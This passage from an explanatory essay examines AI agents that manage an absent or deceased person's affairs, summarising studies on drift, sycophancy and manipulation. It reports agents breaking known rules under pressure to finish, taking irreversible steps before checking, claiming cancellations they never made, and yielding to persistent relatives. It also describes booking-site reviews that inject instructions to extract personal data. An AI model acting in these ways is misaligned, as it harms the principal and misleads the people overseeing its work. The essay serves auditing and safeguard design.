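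Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could always stop and ask the user, but each asked less often than it had when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but only 4.2% of its tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 asked most often during tasks, in 20% of them. The cause of the drop is unclear because the tasks also differed from the judgments in other ways. They didn't show the proposed action or mention permission.

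This gap matters more when nobody is watching. A user at her desk can restore a file from the Trash, but Marta can't, and after 30 days the file is gone. The gap could also mislead relatives who check the agent by asking, "Would you pay this?", because the agent may answer more cautiously than it would act. A rehearsal should use a simulated payment tool to show what the agent does.

Clear written rules help. When the right decision followed from an explicit policy, the three models that Pochampally tested scored between 97% and 100%. But rules work less well when obeying them prevents an agent from finishing its job. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models in simulated workplaces where the user and all the approvers were away. The agents couldn't send anyone a request, so they could obey the rule only by stopping before they reached the goal.

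| Where the rule appeared | Violations without pressure to finish | Violations with it |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually read the rules they broke. In 87 of the 98 violations of document rules that a judge model examined, the agent had written the rule down beforehand. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

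Marta's clauses are written in a document, and she will never be able to repeat them. Whoever maintains her agent should therefore include the relevant clauses in the instructions for every task, leave out any command to keep going until the job is done, and choose a model that does well on tests like this one.

The order of steps matters too. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The best model handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight before finding that no suitable replacement existed, and only then reported a problem. Marta's agent should complete every check, including trying to reach Ana, before it takes a step that nobody can undo.

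### What to do when nobody answers

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the principal decide in advance what should make an agent hand a decision to a human, such as high uncertainty, an unfamiliar situation or high stakes. The principal also needs to decide what happens if no human replies, and each of the obvious fallback policies can do harm.

| Fallback | What the agent would do for Marta | How it could hurt her |
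|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leave every new bill and request alone | Her home insurance lapses and Leo's university withdraws him |
| Preserve assets | Pay insurance and taxes, make urgent repairs | It protects her savings by refusing the education they were meant for |
| Reversible steps only | Reserve places, pay refundable deposits | Deadlines for cancelling pass with nobody to cancel |
| Spending limits | Pay anything reasonable below a cap | Small wrong payments add up, and free actions can still do damage |

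*GenericAgent* (2026) describes a working system with a policy of this kind. Once its user has been away for 30 minutes, the agent may inspect files, write reports, build tools and do reversible local maintenance. It may not make payments, publish anything or make destructive changes. These limits are sensible for one night, but over a six-month coma the ban on payments would itself do damage, because bills would go unpaid.

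Another option is to let software answer provisionally. In *Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026), a stand-in answers an absent developer's pending questions, but leaves a question open if its confidence is below 0.6. The developer can later reject any answer, and the agent must then undo the work that relied on it. By the rule above, a threshold of 0.6 is right when a mistake does one and a half times as much harm as a correct decision does good. That may suit code that a developer can roll back, but it is much too low for the piano. If the developer dies, nobody reviews the answers, so they all become permanent.

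Spending limits are attractive because they cap L without requiring the agent to understand Marta. A limit of £2,000 a month caps her direct losses over a six-month coma at £12,000. It doesn't stop the agent from emailing her medical letters to the wrong relative, and someone who knows the limit can keep asking for sums below it. Even users who are present struggle with costs. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw. Of the 18 aspects of the agent it examined, resource accounting did worst, meeting what the user cared about in only 35.3% of the posts that raised it. Reddit users may be unusually keen to complain, but unlike Marta they can check what the agent has spent.

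A reasonable default for Marta would combine several of these policies. The agent would keep making payments she had already approved, up to a monthly limit, because these don't require it to predict what she would want. It would make a new refundable payment only if someone had agreed to review it before the refund deadline. It would refer everything else to Ana and then to a solicitor, and sell nothing unless a clause required it. If neither replied by Friday, Leo would lose his place on the summer course, even though Marta would probably have been glad to pay for it.

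## How the agent drifts without anyone intending it

Marta's clauses and fallback rules help only while the agent keeps acting on them. *Drift* is a change in an agent's identity, values or behaviour that its principal did not authorise. Ordinary use and maintenance can cause it, even if nobody attacks the agent.

| Source of drift | What it might look like in Marta's agent |
|---|---|
| The persona loses its hold on the model | After a restart, the software leaves her instructions out of what the model reads |
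| A long conversation pulls behaviour away | After a hundred messages from a grieving Ana, the replies sound less and less like Marta |
| Accumulated memories change the agent | Years of notes about haggling with builders make it stingy about school fees |
| Someone replaces the underlying model | The provider retires the old model, and the new one applies the same clauses differently |

Each source needs a different repair, and a single odd reply rarely reveals which one is at work.

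### An agent called Paul

Paul was a personal agent that ran around the clock on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through the chat service Discord. Between conversations, a timer triggered "heartbeats", automated checks for anything that needed doing. In February 2026, after a run of heartbeats, the user sent an ordinary greeting. The agent replied as if Paul were somebody else and said it had no direct access to Discord. The user answered, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the next reply sounded like Paul again.

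In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) reconstructed the incident from a backup. He first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had crowded out the persona. But nothing went wrong in 46 tests with Paul's instructions in place, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

The real cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which put Paul's persona in the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a model reads before the conversation) when a session started but left it out when the session resumed. In one logged test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 between the first turn and the second. The conversation history stayed intact, so the model could still read that it had been Paul, but it was no longer instructed to be him.

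Fraile Navarro then deliberately recreated the fault. The software supplied the persona on every turn in "anchored" sessions and only on the first turn in the others. After between one and 15 heartbeats, 37 of the 40 unanchored sessions failed in some way when a human wrote to the agent, compared with none of the 20 anchored ones. Fifteen heartbeats did no more damage than one. When a rich human conversation replaced the heartbeats, none of 20 unanchored agents disowned Paul. Restoring the instructions restored the Paul persona in all ten sessions tested.

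The correction that had worked on Discord was unreliable. It restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions, and even a normal conversation didn't mean that Paul had returned. When Fraile Navarro asked 18 apparently recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", 17 identified themselves primarily as Claude, the underlying assistant, and one as Paul. All 17 anchored agents identified themselves as Paul. He chose this scoring method after the coders disagreed, but his planned method gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). In another test, ten unanchored agents received a greeting that didn't mention Paul's name. All ten chatted normally but identified themselves as Claude when asked.

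The study covered one model family and one software setup, and later versions of the software fix the fault. It measured what the agents called themselves and how they handled messages, but did not test whether they would have spent money differently.

Still, the conditions that broke Paul are similar to those of an agent that manages an estate. Such an agent mostly runs scheduled checks on bills and deadlines, and it rarely has the long personal conversations that kept the persona going. Paul's user knew what Paul was like and happened to send a message that exposed the problem. If the same fault removed Marta's clauses, the agent would follow its own general good sense instead of hers, but an insurance company would still get polite, competent emails and have no reason to complain.

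Before each payment, ordinary software should therefore check that the signed text of the clauses is in the model's input, and block the payment if it isn't, rather than rely on the agent to read the clauses from a file every time. A fingerprint of the text, like those in a tamper-evident log, would make this check easy.

### The Assistant Axis

The unanchored agents fell back on Claude's default identity. Language models first learn to imitate all kinds of writers and characters, and further training then teaches them to act as a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how far a model has moved from that role.

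They had three open-weight models answer questions in 275 roles, ranging from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity as long lists of numbers. Subtracting one average from another gives a direction in that space of numbers:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the default assistant − average activity in the other roles

The model's position along this direction shows how assistant-like it is at a given point in a reply. Roles such as consultant and evaluator lie towards one end, and roles such as hermit and ghost lie towards the other.

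Lu and colleagues then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with coding and writing. They moved furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Messages that moved them away included emotional confessions, demands to describe inner experience, challenges to reflect on their own workings, and requests to write in a particular voice.

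Griefbots invite all of these kinds of message. A mourner confides in the bot, asks what being dead is like, asks whether it is really the person who died, and wants to hear that person's voice. Models drift after such messages, plausibly because the messages call for a confidant or a character, whereas a request for a checklist calls for an assistant. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the models seem to have responded mainly to what the user had just written. In one conversation, practical questions brought a model back to acting as an assistant.

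A model that drifts away from its assistant persona can endanger the user. Models that started further from that persona tended to give more harmful answers to a later harmful question. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

Lu and colleagues propose *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis and pushes the model's activity back up whenever it falls below that minimum. Capping reduced harmful answers to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

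Capping keeps the model close to the assistant, though, rather than to Marta. A faithful replica of a bitter, sarcastic grandfather should be very different from a helpful consultant, so capping could protect his family by making the replica less like him. That is probably justified when a bereaved person is in distress, but the company should disclose the change. It is uncertain how much a replica would drift without capping, because the conversation tests used simulated users and models with no persona to maintain.

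### Long conversations

Personas that differ sharply from the assistant tend to soften as a conversation goes on. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports on three models that played a cold character and a sarcastic one for 100 turns. The cold character grew more empathetic, and both moved towards the model's default manner. The woman who was forgetting her father's stern side might find his griefbot growing less stern too, even if she never asked for that.

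The effect can be large. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play students with ADHD who talked to a friend about their school day. Judge models rated the student's visible symptoms from 0 to 54 in each 28-message conversation. With no intervention, the average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end.

The persona was in the system prompt throughout, so supplying it on every turn didn't prevent this, although it worked perfectly for Paul. An agent can evidently keep its name while losing the traits that go with it. One proposed explanation is that the instructions at the start get a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that found significant drift within eight rounds of a model talking to itself.

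An agent that talks to another agent can also take on the other's role. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) paired a simulated client with a simulated adviser. With the usual way of storing the conversation, human annotators found this role switch in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the models. The researchers then labelled every past message "self" or "partner" before showing it to each agent, and the annotators found no such cases. Marta's agent could use the same labels when it negotiates with an insurer's chatbot, so that it doesn't start arguing the insurer's case.

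The length of a session may itself cause less drift than one would expect. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real working sessions, mostly programming, from 29 donors. At several points in a session, the researchers copied its state, asked the copy questions about itself and then discarded the copy, so the questions couldn't influence the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it kept to an assistant's usual manner. For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length.

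In the main test, 23 models continued from one session of 9,643 steps, and 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real work than after the filler. For example, a model might say it has no favourite programming language after the filler but choose Python after the real work. Ding and colleagues tracked the drift through all 57 sessions and found that it was present at the first checkpoint and did not grow afterwards. It also persisted through *compaction*, in which the software replaces a long history with a summary. Over 169 compactions, the average change in the drift was 0.03 points.

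The size of the effect is uncertain. The average gap across sessions was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but the five judge models disagreed even about its direction. They agreed much more about which models drift more. Also, most models in the main test were continuing a session that another model had produced.

If drift often starts early, an audit of a freshly started agent can miss it. The auditor should question copies of the agent taken in the middle of its ordinary work.

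### Memories that change the agent

Marta's agent carries notes from one job to the next, and these can mislead it even if every note is true. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave models memories of someone's personal habits, then set them unrelated professional tasks. For instance, a memory that the user skims novels could lead an agent to choose "quick" checks over "comprehensive" ones before merging a large product catalogue.

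With such memories, the eight models worsened 38% to 83% of the important settings, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible. When they reused the memories in different tasks, 85% of the effect remained in one model and 41% in another.

Memory software often made matters worse by dropping the context of a choice. "Marta took the cheapest flight to Lisbon" might become "Marta prefers the cheapest option". This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to apply Marta's tastes, because her cheap flights do reflect those tastes but are poor evidence of how well she would want her house insured.

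Repeated summarising can also change how strong a preference looks, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates. "Marta would rather the children studied near home" could turn into "Marta wants the children to study near home", and later into "the children must study near home". Neither change looks like a serious error on its own. The paper suggests comparing the agent's current memory with a fixed reference record, which for Marta would be her original interview.

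Correcting a mistake may not remove its effects. In an experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026), researchers edited an agent's description of itself, let it collect 50 memories and then restored the original description. By one measure, its output was still about 98% as far from the starting point as before the repair. The memories may have preserved the change, but they had added little to the drift in the first place, so this explanation needs more testing.

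Agents' values seem to drift less often than their style or settings. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, simulated about 1,200 people whose backgrounds and values came from the World Values Survey, a large international poll. Each agent had about six conversations on subjects such as unemployment benefits, typically with someone from another culture, and kept a summary of each one. A judge model compared the values an agent expressed in its first two conversations with those it expressed over its whole history.

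| Model | Drifted, strict standard | Drifted, lenient standard | Expressed its assigned values at the start, strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 0.8% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 1.0% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.4% | 2.4% | 32.1% |

The low drift rates are less reassuring because more than half the agents failed to express their assigned values from the beginning (last column), and an agent that is consistently wrong doesn't count as drifting. The errors also went in similar directions. People with moderate positions on both of the survey's main scales made up 19.8% of the assigned profiles but only 6.6% to 13.0% of the final ones. If many families used such agents, the agents could misrepresent moderate people as a group even though few individual agents drifted.

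Six conversations are also very few for an agent meant to run for decades. If the strict rates applied again to each new set of six conversations, between 17% and 48% of agents would have drifted after sixty conversations. The rates may not compound like this, since the drift in Ding and colleagues' sessions appeared early and then levelled off.

### A new model with the same instructions

No provider is likely to keep a model running until Marta's youngest grandchild graduates. When a new model takes over, the obvious approach is to give it the same persona, memories and rules and assume the agent is unchanged.

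Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with three open-weight models in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. They gave each model the same persona and the same memories of having resisted pressure to cut corners. Each agent then made decisions in 12 regulated fields while someone pressed it to break the rules. Gemma complied in 97.1% of runs, DeepSeek in 94.5% and GLM in 93.8%. Switching between Gemma and either of the others changed behaviour more than restarting the same model did, but switching between DeepSeek and GLM did not.

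These differences are small, and the one between Gemma and DeepSeek is barely statistically significant. A more important result for auditors is that every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run. Asking a new model whether it will respect Marta's clauses therefore doesn't help predict whether it will.

The same persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other two models. Adding a note that the infrastructure had changed, but not the agent's identity or values, didn't measurably help any of the three.

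A replacement model may also make worse use of the old one's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, had two small models record the same invented histories and then answer questions from each other's records. With free-form notes, one model's accuracy rose by 9.9 percentage points when it used the other's records, while the other model's fell by 13.3. With facts stored in a fixed format, such as "project A – deadline – Friday", accuracy barely changed.

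Most errors with free-form notes came from facts that the first model never wrote down. Rewriting the notes without the original history did not restore 90% of normal performance in any of the 48 cases, but going back to the history did in 34 of 48 cases for one direction of the switch between models. Marta's executor should therefore keep her letters and the full interview, however good the agent's summary seems.

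### Repeated probes against a frozen baseline

To detect drift, an auditor can ask the agent the same questions at intervals and compare the answers with an early set. Luo and Laban asked their agents about their concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again during it. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

drift = 1 − cosine similarity of the two answers

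Identical answers score 0, and the score rises as answers differ more in meaning. This suits open-ended answers, but a serious change can still score low if the wording is similar, as with "pay the fee" and "don't pay the fee".

For an agent that makes decisions, counting changed decisions is simpler. Suppose an auditor gives Marta's agent 50 test cases and saves its answers as the baseline. Even an unchanged agent will answer a few differently the next time, because language models are somewhat random. The auditor can measure how often this happens by restarting the same agent several times, as Kang and colleagues did. If the rate is 5%, an unchanged agent will differ from the baseline on an average of 2.5 of the 50 cases.

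An alarm set at five changes would go off by chance in about 10% of tests. Raising the threshold to eight would reduce that to 0.3%, or about once in 26 years of monthly testing, so eight or more changes should prompt an investigation. The test is more likely to catch large drift than small drift.

| True share of answers that change | Chance of eight or more changes |
|---|---|
| 5% (normal) | 0.3% |
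| 10% | 12% |
| 15% | 48% |
| 20% | 81% |

A single test would therefore usually miss a doubling of the normal rate. Using more cases or adding up results over several months would help. As with the sealed decisions, the arithmetic holds only if the cases are independent. A total can also hide a serious change, so if the agent once refused to sell the house and now agrees, the auditor should investigate that change separately.

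The baseline has to stay frozen because slow drift can otherwise go unnoticed. Suppose one more answer changes permanently each month. An auditor who compares each month with the one before will usually find around three or four changed answers, too few to trigger the alarm. If the auditor compares with the original answers instead, the number of changes will reach about ten after eight months.

The agent should handle the cases with simulated tools, as in Marta's rehearsals. The auditor should run them on a copy of the agent and then discard the copy, as Ding and colleagues did. Otherwise, the agent may store the test in its memory and repeat its old answers. Probes can only detect change, so if the agent misrepresented Marta on the first day, it will pass every test by continuing to do so. For this reason, the frozen answers should be ones that Marta checked herself.

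### Keeping the agent in place

Re-anchoring means giving the agent its persona again as it works. Leins and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. Repeating the full persona from time to time slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%, and a short reminder slowed it by 22% to 27%. The best method, which slowed the decline by 87%, had a second model compare the agent's recent behaviour with its early behaviour and write a specific correction. No method stopped the drift completely. Re-anchoring only once the drift was measurable worked no better overall than re-anchoring on a fixed schedule.

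For a replica of a stern father, a specific correction might be "You have agreed with her three times in a row, and he usually objected first." The second model needs a reliable record of how often he objected, or it will correct the agent towards a generic stern father.

A generic reminder could do harm. Ding and colleagues restored their models' usual manner with a short exchange that began by reminding the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences. That reminder suits a programming tool, but it would erase a replica's persona. On some formatting tasks, a similar message that didn't mention the persona worked just as well, so part of the benefit may come from interrupting the conversation.

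Hu and Long separate the signed will from later memory, which protects the text of the will but not the agent's interpretation of it. An auditor can measure how much the later memories influence the agent by running the 50 cases twice, once with the will and all the memories and once with only the will and Marta's original records. If the two runs differ on a payment, the later memories are the likely cause, and the auditor can remove them in batches to find which ones are responsible. Restarting the agent without removing those memories wouldn't help, because it would load them again.

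The model needs its own test at every upgrade, in which the old and new versions handle the same cases before the new one gets access to any money. If they disagree, the sealed decisions Marta left for this purpose can show which version's decisions are closer to hers. The new version may be right where the old one had long misread her clauses.

### Drift or growth

An agent might change in some ways that the person would have too. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for living users. Its system keeps what came up in the latest exchange separate from its lasting profile of the user, and revises the profile only when the evidence is good enough. That works because a living user's preferences change and her own messages show it, but after she dies, every new message comes from somebody else.

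Suppose a man's letters from the 1990s show that he opposed same-sex marriage, and his agent controls the money he left for his grandchildren's weddings. After months of conversations with a grandson who is about to marry a man, the agent changes its mind and offers to pay. Plenty of real grandparents have changed their minds after conversations like these, but the agent might have done the same whoever it represented.

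One test is to replay the conversations with a copy of the agent that has no information about the grandfather. If the copy also ends up offering to pay, the agent's change is not evidence about him in particular, although he might still have changed as many others did. The case for growth is stronger if the agent can point to something in his life, such as a letter in which he regretted condemning his daughter's divorce.

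The agent's behavior can also change while its values stay the same. If fees triple, an agent that asks for a higher limit may be applying Marta's original priorities to new facts. The auditor can give those facts to a version of the agent that has only her will and original records. If that version reaches the same conclusion, the facts are probably enough to explain the change.

*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) describes a system that makes each change to a persona an explicit revision and runs the old and new versions through the same situations. After one revision, a score for how well behaviour matched the intended change rose from 0.43 to 0.96. Such a comparison shows whether a revision took effect, but not whether the person would have approved of it.

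The principal can authorise some changes in advance. Marta could let her agent follow her children's changing views on religion and marriage, but never on gambling. On subjects she didn't mention, the agent should record its new view as a proposal and keep acting on the old one. Under the definition used here, even a change she would have welcomed is drift if she never authorised it. This is strict, but the alternative is to let the agent decide which of its own changes she would have liked. A principal who is only out of contact can read the proposals when she returns and adopt any she agrees with.

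## How relatives, companies and counterparties can manipulate the agent

Drift can happen without anyone causing it, but Marta's agent controls money and acts with her authority, so several people could also gain by manipulating it. Her son could get back the money she kept from him. The company that runs the agent could sell things through it, a landlord or insurer could get better terms out of it, and a thief could pretend to be any of them. Marta would have been the most likely to notice this, since she knew what she wanted and which of her relatives was short of money.

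Relatives can manipulate the agent most easily, because they often supply its memories. Suppose Marta left 40 letters about her son, 30 of them angry about his gambling and 10 forgiving. If he gives the agent the 10 forgiving letters and two of the angry ones, 83% of the letters it reads will be forgiving instead of 25%, even though every letter is genuine. He may not think of this as cheating, any more than the Chinese granddaughter did when she left the family's shame out of her grandmother's bot.

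### The words of Christopher Pelkey

A relative can also write the dead person's words, as Stacey Wales did for an AI avatar of her brother, Chris Pelkey. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Pelkey in 2021 after Pelkey got out of his truck at a red light and walked towards Horcasitas's car. WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* reports that ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing and that the video came last. The avatar said it was an AI recreation, thanked those who had spoken and told Horcasitas that it believed in forgiveness. According to the magazine Worth, the judge praised the video and imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter, a year more than the state had asked for.

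There is a reasonable case for allowing the video. Arizona lets victims give their statements in any digital format, as the family's lawyer told the Copper Courier, and the avatar said at the start what it was. Mealey's' *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) summarises the state and the family's argument on appeal that the video clearly credited Wales as its maker and was no different from any other video at such hearings. Wales also wrote a more forgiving message than she would have given herself, which counts in her favour.

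The case against the avatar is that it presented Wales's opinion to the judge as a first-person statement by her brother, whom nobody could question. If she had said "I think he would have forgiven you", the judge could have considered how well she knew him. Wales was also vouching for her own script when the avatar told the court, in her brother's voice, that the video was "a true representation" of who he was.

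On 30 September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out the sentence, because the sentencing judge had relied on an unreliable AI video of the victim. Horcasitas must now be sentenced again. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the appeals judges as saying that no Arizona case had addressed whether such a depiction is admissible as victim impact evidence.

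The court's worry about reliability seems right, because nobody could check Wales's guesses even if every word was correct. Oddly, the judge gave a longer sentence than the prosecution wanted after hearing a plea for forgiveness, perhaps because the video made the judge feel the loss more keenly. Wales was open about what she had done, and there is no sign that she meant to mislead anyone. But a relative who wanted money could use the same method, and an agent's audience may not be told who wrote the script.

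### Models yield to whoever is talking to them

Relatives who can't write the agent's words can still argue with it. Language models are prone to *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophancy when the user is speaking for somebody else.

The study's 450 cases were based on clinical guidelines and reference works, with a third each about older adults, children and animals. A simulated caregiver consulted a model playing a doctor or vet for up to five exchanges. The caregiver asked neutral questions in some conversations and, in others with the same medical facts, kept asking for an option that was worse for the patient. The table covers only cases in which the model's first answer to the neutral question was appropriate.

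| Model | Inappropriate advice by the fifth reply, neutral caregiver | Same, caregiver who wants the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Persistence had the largest effect. When a caregiver wanted the worse option, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases in its first reply, 42.0% by its second and 70.2% by its fifth. In one conversation it offered an acid-suppressing drug for a baby who didn't need it, while still listing its objections. The caregiver's manner mattered much less. Emotional pressure, claims of authority and similar tactics added only two to seven percentage points when the caregiver didn't ask for anything in particular.

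The researchers also took 112 of the cases about older adults and had either the patient or the patient's adult child make the same bad request. The request raised the failure rate by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yielding to a patient is defensible because patients are entitled to make poor choices about their own bodies. Their children have no right to make those choices for them, but the models gave in to the children just as readily. When the models gave in to a caregiver, they asked about the patient's preferences, or suggested checking them, only 12.6% of the time.

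The true effect may be much smaller than the table suggests. Another language model judged the replies, and two medical trainees checked a sample. In that sample, the judge model found a failure rate 46.7 points higher when the caregiver wanted the worse option, while the trainees found increases of 20.0 and 16.7 points. The simulated caregivers kept asking because the researchers had told them to, and real ones may give up sooner. The study also judged replies against good medical care, not the patient's own wishes, so it doesn't measure how often a model would go against those wishes when the patient is unconscious. It does show that a persistent relative can change a model's replies substantially. That matters for Marta's agent, because her son can write to it every day and she can never reply.

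Telling the model to put the patient first helps somewhat. In the children's cases, Mishra and colleagues found that this instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1% to 32.4%.

### A provider with something to sell

The company that runs an agent writes its instructions, so it doesn't have to argue with the agent. *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) uses three fictional products to explore what could follow. The researchers say that such products are already technically possible and legal.

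In the MaNana scenario, a woman named Bianca uploads text and voice messages from her grandmother Laura, who died seven years ago. She can't afford the 50-euro monthly subscription, so she picks the free version with advertisements. The bot imitates Laura's dialect and even her typing errors. One evening, while Bianca is cooking carbonara from Laura's recipe, the bot advises her to order some from a delivery service instead, which Laura would never have done. When Bianca decides to stop using the bot, she finds that she can delete her account but not the bot itself.

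The other two scenarios are about emotional pressure. In Paren't, a dying mother trains a bot for her eight-year-old son. The bot corrects him when he speaks of her in the past tense, and later describes an upcoming in-person meeting with him. In Stay, a father secretly builds a bot of himself for his two adult children. When his son ignores the invitation, the service keeps sending reminders, some written by the bot. His daughter finds the daily conversations exhausting but feels guilty about stopping, because her father wanted them.

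These scenarios aren't evidence that any company has behaved this way. At the SXSW festival in 2026, Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind still used a hypothetical to describe the risk. According to Worth, she imagined a platform that notices how attached a user has become to a simulated grandfather, raises the price to $5,000 a month, and threatens to delete the simulation if the user doesn't pay. Her colleague Iason Gabriel said more generally that a conversation with a generative ghost feels as if it has two parties, but the company is always a third.

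Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that providers explain the risks to users, restrict griefbots to adults, obtain consent from both the person represented and the people who will talk to the bot, and retire bots in a dignified way. They also recommend that providers ask relatives questions while they build a bot, such as whether the dead person ever said how they would like to be remembered. They don't think a ban on recreating relatives without consent is feasible, partly because providers would struggle to verify consent. These rules are sensible but rely on providers to restrain themselves, and providers earn money from the advertising.

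A provider could also profit without making the agent say anything out of character. Suppose it earns a 5% commission from a bookseller whose prices are 10% above the market, and sets Marta's agent to buy there. Books for Leo that sell for £500 elsewhere would cost £550, and the provider would earn £27.50. Marta's clauses let the agent pay booksellers, so an auditor who only checked each payment against them would miss the overcharge and would have to compare prices to find it.

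### Websites that ask for too much

Other companies also try to steer agents that book and buy things. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated booking sites. An agent succeeded only if it bought the right option, shared only the details the service needed, asked before sharing either of two details the user had named, stayed within its spending authority and reported truthfully. Success rates ranged from 2% to 82%. A simple rule-based program that read the same pages succeeded every time, so the tasks were solvable.

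Each of the 192 booking situations had an ordinary version and nine variants, each with one change. In the most harmful variant, Liu added two "recommended" fields to a form, neither of which the service needed. The share of agents' attempts that sent an unneeded detail rose from 2.4% to 58%, and the share that sent a sensitive one, such as a health condition or Social Security number, rose from 1.9% to 24%. Customer reviews containing instructions to AI assistants were also effective. When a review asked for personal details, the company received at least one of them in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the review.

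Sponsored labels and countdown timers had little effect, raising bookings of the more expensive promoted option from 11% to 12% and 14% respectively. The user's instruction to choose the cheapest option that met the requirements may have protected the agent. If so, Marta has a good reason to write down how the agent should choose as well as what it should buy.

In the most common breach, the agent sent a detail that the user had asked to be consulted about. This happened in 22% of the ordinary attempts and had nothing to do with pressure from the site. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the agent's mistake was not asking first. The problem is worse when the principal is absent and can't be consulted. A version of the rule-based program that never asked questions but did everything else right succeeded only 51% of the time. Marta should therefore decide in advance which details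 the agent may share and with whom, and name someone it can consult about the rest.

Companies also try to talk people out of cancelling, with discounts, pauses and exit surveys. Liu ran 1,343 cancellations in which the user had ruled out offers beforehand, and no agent accepted one. In another 1,343 without that instruction, agents accepted an offer or a pause 168 times, all with four of the models. One sentence ruling out offers in Marta's instructions could prevent this. The executor should still check bank statements, because in 184 of the 440 cases where the agent failed to cancel, it reported that it had cancelled.

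### Negotiating against the agent

An agent that settles an insurance claim or sells a car for Marta will face someone who wants a different price. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) applies duties from the law of agency to this situation in a companion benchmark, *SovereignNegotiation-Bench*. The benchmark has 1,764 scenarios, which combine each of 252 situations with seven tactics used by the other side. The agent knows the worst terms its principal would accept, what it must ask about first, and some private facts, such as a deadline.

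Loyalty means never agreeing to terms worse than the principal's limit. The agent must also stay within its authority and keep secrets. A "faithful success" requires the agent to reach the right outcome without breaching any of these three duties. Liu separately measures diligence and candour towards the principal.

Faithful success ranged from 6% to 75% across 17 open-weight models, compared with 92% for a careful rule-based program. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The share was 18% for the best model and 96% for the worst. An executor who sees only that the agent got a deal therefore knows little about whether it served Marta well.

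The commonest failure among most of the models was revealing the limit. In a dispute over an internet bill, one agent asked for a credit of $165 but added that its client would accept $145 or more. It got exactly $145. Liu measured what this sort of disclosure costs as a share of the possible gain:

share = (agreed price − limit) ÷ (best achievable price − limit)

Suppose Marta would accept no less than £4,000 for her car, and a careful agent could get up to £5,000. The careful program captured an average of 0.7 of the possible gain, equivalent to selling the car for £4,700. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the program's share fell to zero, as if the car had sold for £4,000. The same sentence cut two language models' share by about 0.3 in cases where they would otherwise have kept the limit secret and reached a deal.

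These losses are close to a worst case, because the simulated opponent exploited every disclosure and real opponents often don't. In both benchmarks, Liu also didn't test any leading closed models, and turned off or limited reasoning in the models that had it. The best current agents may therefore do considerably better.

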